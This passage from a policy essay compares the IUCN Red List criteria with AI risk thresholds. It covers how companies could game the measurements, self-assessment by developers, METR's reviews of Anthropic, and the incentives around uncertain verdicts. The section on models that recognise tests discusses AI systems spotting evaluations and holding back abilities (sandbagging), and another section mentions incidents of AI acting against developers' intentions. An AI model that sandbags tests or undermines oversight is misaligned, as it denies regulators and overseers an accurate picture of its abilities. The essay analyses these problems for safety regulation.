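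Companies could still manipulate some of the measurements. Anterola and colleagues point out that a company could delay a release to stay below a limit on pace, which is why the pace route includes unreleased models. The mix of tasks is easier to manipulate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task. An overall success rate of 46% would mean that 39% of the tasks were monitoring. If that share rose to 47%, the success rate would pass 50% without any improvement in the agents. A company over the cut-off could get back under it by giving agents more of the coding tasks.

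The routes can also fail together, because the same company supplies the evidence for most of them. Outside reviewers help, but they depend on the company for access. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

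More routes also give people more to argue about, especially the cause of a speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist questions whether AI assistance explains the acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and the commenter suggests that Anthropic just benefited from the same training method later. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it thinks AI accounts for most of it now, though its reasons are redacted.

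Another commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that Anthropic's scores also fit a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a rival explanation for the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once.

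These alternatives are serious, but how much they matter depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator had to prove that AI caused a speed-up, a plausible alternative could keep a company below the threshold for years. The pace route puts the burden on the company, much as criterion A applies its lenient thresholds only when assessors understand the cause of a decline. A company whose pace had doubled would have to show from its own records that reasoning training or delayed research explained most of the increase. This would produce some false alarms, but only the company has the records to correct them.

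The any-one rule also favors critics in disputes, because a critic has to win on only one route while the company has to win on all of them. Companies would therefore challenge many verdicts, and the regulator would need a procedure for handling challenges, as the IUCN has. But the IUCN's procedure can take more than a year, and a developer could release several new models in that time. A 60-day limit would suit AI better, with the safeguards staying in force until the ruling.

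## Where the comparison between species and AI models fails

The five-route threshold copies rules designed for species such as frogs and turtles, and those rules could be misleading when applied to AI companies. Some differences only prevent a regulator from borrowing the Red List's numbers, while others weaken the verdict itself.

### A test score is not a measure of harm

Extinction means a population has reached zero, so a count of the survivors directly measures how close a species is to it. Even a very simple model shows the link. Suppose each individual reproduces at a rate *b* and dies at a lower rate *d*. The probability that chance alone eventually wipes out a population of *N* individuals is then

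(*d* / *b*)^*N*

If births exceed deaths by 5%, the chance of extinction is 61% for a population of 10, 9% for 50 and 0.0005% for 250. If deaths outnumber births, extinction is certain. Real populations also have bad years, which increase the risk, but the model explains why small numbers and falling numbers are both dangerous.

No such formula connects a score of 52% on virology questions to the probability of an attack. Somebody has to want to attack, get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory. Under the IUCN's grades of evidence, the score would be "suspected" evidence of harm at best.

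The link is strongest for cyberattacks, where estimates can be checked against records of real break-ins. It is much weaker for biology, where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a number. For loss of human control over AI, there is hardly any link. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

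Population theory has gaps too. According to Akçakaya and colleagues, biologists developed it mainly for organisms that live as separate individuals, and it needs more work for clonal and colonial ones. Assessors still apply the criteria to corals and fungi, so a rule can be useful before its theory is complete. But the IUCN would accept a new criterion only if it had both a causal and a statistical link to extinction. Many AI tests have a plausible causal link to harm, but hardly any have a statistical one.

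A regulator can therefore copy the any-one rule but can't claim that its cut-offs correspond to a known level of danger. The five-route threshold partly avoids this problem because it depends only on whether AI speeds up research, but how much harm the faster research would do is still unknown.

### Few models and no catastrophe

Researchers have checked the Red List criteria against real extinctions, although only for a few well-studied groups. Nobody can do the same for AI thresholds, because no model has yet caused a catastrophe.

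A clean record is weak evidence of safety when there are so few cases. Suppose developers have released 50 leading models without a catastrophe. Even if each release had carried a 6% risk, the chance of getting through all 50 safely would have been about 5% (0.94⁵⁰). The record also comes from models that were less capable than the next ones will be.

Aviation and other industries improved their safety rules by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI developers may not be able to do this, because the first serious accident could be irreversible or affect the whole world.

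Smaller incidents can provide some of the missing evidence. Cotra describes a recent wave of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions, after which OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Anterola and colleagues expect the incident reports required by European and Californian law to improve estimates of harm. A regulator could use these reports to check whether models above a cut-off cause more trouble than models below it.

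This could work fairly soon for cyberattacks. One project has already used AI agents to find 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, so researchers can compare test scores with what models find in real programs. It would work less well for rare disasters, because a model that causes many small incidents isn't necessarily the one most likely to cause a large one.

For now, any cut-off is partly a guess, and AI regulators should expect to revise it. The IUCN has kept its thresholds fixed since 2001 so that categories stay comparable. AI regulators can't keep theirs fixed, but they could apply each new cut-off to older models too, which would show whether a difference in results came from the models or from the new rule.

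### Ten years against a few months

Criterion A measures declines over at least ten years, whereas a developer may release several models in one year, so a regulator needs a much shorter period. But the shorter the period, the harder it is to distinguish a real acceleration from an error in the scores.

Suppose a company's models normally gain 16.4 points a year on a capability index, the baseline for Anthropic's models, and each score has a random error of about 3 points. If the regulator compares two models, the chance that normal progress looks at least twice as fast is as follows:

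| Time between the two models | Normal gain | Chance of a false doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.1 points | 17% |
| 6 months | 8.2 points | 3% |
| 12 months | 16.4 points | under 0.01% |

Requiring progress five times as fast over three months would make false alarms as rare as in the 12-month row, but it would miss a company that had doubled its pace.

Outside reviews also go out of date quickly. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published it. According to Mowshowitz, the estimated speed-up of Anthropic's research rose from "at least" 1.5 times to about 1.9 times in six weeks, although part of the rise came from adding unreleased models to the data.

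The Red List already adjusts its measurement periods to the organism, using ten years for a vole and 105 for a turtle. A regulator could similarly adjust its periods to the speed of AI development, but it should not simply count releases in place of generations, because a developer can choose when to release a model. A fixed period of 12 months for pace and more frequent tests for the other routes would make the difference in speed manageable.

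### Models that recognise tests

A survey doesn't change how many frogs live in a stream, but some AI models show signs of recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily hold back an ability. If it did, its score would always be too low, whereas ordinary measurement errors can make a score too high or too low. Anterola and colleagues mention holding back as a possible reason why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's biology trials.

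Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability passes the test 90% of the time, and one without it always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability drops to 9%. If a capable model also held back in 30% of tests, and so failed them, a failure would lower the probability only to 27%. In both cases, a pass would prove that the model has the ability.

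Repeating the test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help if the model holds back every time. Assessors should therefore raise the upper end of the plausible range and require stronger evidence for "not met" than for "met". A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines tests of its tendencies more than tests of its capabilities, and most capability thresholds depend on capability tests. Test recognition will probably still lead to more verdicts of "not determined".

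### Developers assess their own products

Most Red List assessors are unpaid and have nothing to sell, and they publish the evidence for each listing. AI developers test products they are about to sell, and they largely control what outsiders can see.

Checks inside the companies are often weak too. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve safety frameworks zero for internal audit. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude of one of the company's risk assessments, and Claude was the AI system being assessed.

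METR published three documents on Anthropic's evidence in October and November 2026, on different terms:

| Subject | What METR saw | What Anthropic could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from misaligned models (October) | Only the internal version of the August risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it | Nothing |
| Risk from automated research (November) | The private report and extensive internal data | Non-public information | METR describes every cut that mattered to its conclusions |
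| Speed of Anthropic's research (November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews with staff | Non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October document, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, concerns models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from such models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or training. This reason for considering the risk low will weaken as the models improve.

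Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In the November review, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, though it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It had been more critical in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests of research ability.

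For the assessment of research speed, METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic removed. According to Mowshowitz, the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check how METR judged whether something might soon slow the acceleration.

Anthropic has a reasonable motive for secrecy, but an outsider who disagrees with METR has much less information than the critics of the hawksbill listing had. Those critics could check some of the sources.

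Giving outsiders more access is one remedy. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators access similar to its employees', and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

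Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

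METR's findings still have some value despite these strong objections. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, according to Bot Mutiny, although it received free use of the company's models. It also published conclusions that were less favourable than the company's own. The comparison with banks fails mainly because a bank supervisor's authority comes from the law, whereas METR's comes from the company it examines.

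Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluators. A catastrophe would harm outsiders, but they would gain less than company staff from faster development, so they might balance safety and speed differently. Cotra also thinks it is too early to rely on outside verification, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, a problem that fixed cut-offs would reduce.

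Self-assessment is the most damaging difference, because the other safeguards in the Red List's rules depend on honestly reported ranges and complete evidence. It is also the easiest difference to change by law. A government could require developers to give outside assessors access and let those assessors make the final assessment.

### Who pays for a false alarm

Assessors who wrongly list a beetle as Endangered lose almost nothing themselves, although a mining company may have to pay for a survey. An AI developer that wrongly decides its own model is dangerous may have to delay releasing it while competitors sell theirs. Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts weaker thresholds, the others face pressure to match it.

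This can affect a verdict even when the developer is honest. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm for society as a whole. The verdict should then be "met" at any probability above 10%. If the developer suffers all the harm from a false alarm but only a fifth of the harm from a miss, then a miss is only 1.8 times as bad for the developer, and its own cut-off is 1 / (1 + 1.8), or about 36%. The developer would accept risks between 10% and 36% that society would not.

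Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes resisted this pressure and adopted precautionary safeguards, but a rule shouldn't depend on every company doing the same. Separating the assessment from the decision about what to do, as Canada does for species, would help only if the developer didn't control the assessment. The first safeguards triggered should also be ones that do little damage if the alarm is false.

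### Whether "not determined" becomes a refuge

A developer with a "not determined" verdict is in a similar position to the company that wants to log the forest where the Data Deficient frog lives. Whether the developer has a reason to test its models depends on the consequences it faces under that verdict.

Suppose the safeguards for "met" cost a developer 10 units, those for "not met" cost nothing, and a full set of tests costs 1. If *q* is the probability that the tests will show "met", testing costs the developer 10*q* + 1 on average. Testing saves the developer money only if this is less than the cost of staying at "not determined".

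| Cost of "not determined" | When testing saves the developer money |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 4 | If the probability of "met" is below 30% |
| 10 | If the probability of "met" is below 90% |

The middle row is the most troubling. Light safeguards for undetermined cases encourage testing by companies that expect a result below the threshold, while those most likely to be over it would rather not know. The five-route threshold needs its 90-day limit for this reason.

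If "not determined" carries the same obligations as "met", a company gains nothing by leaving the question open, but one that is almost sure it has crossed the threshold still has no reason to confirm it. Something similar has already happened with biology thresholds. Eleven months after provisionally adding safeguards to Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" whether a model passed its biology threshold, according to a document on Opus 4.7 quoted by Anterola and colleagues. OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in April 2026. The safeguards stayed in place despite the uncertainty, but the question still had no firm answer.

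Full safeguards by default could also be unfair to small developers. If the tests cost 8 units instead of 1, testing would save money only when the probability of "met" was below 20%, and many companies' harmless models would remain undetermined. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the rule to the largest developers or paying for independent tests.
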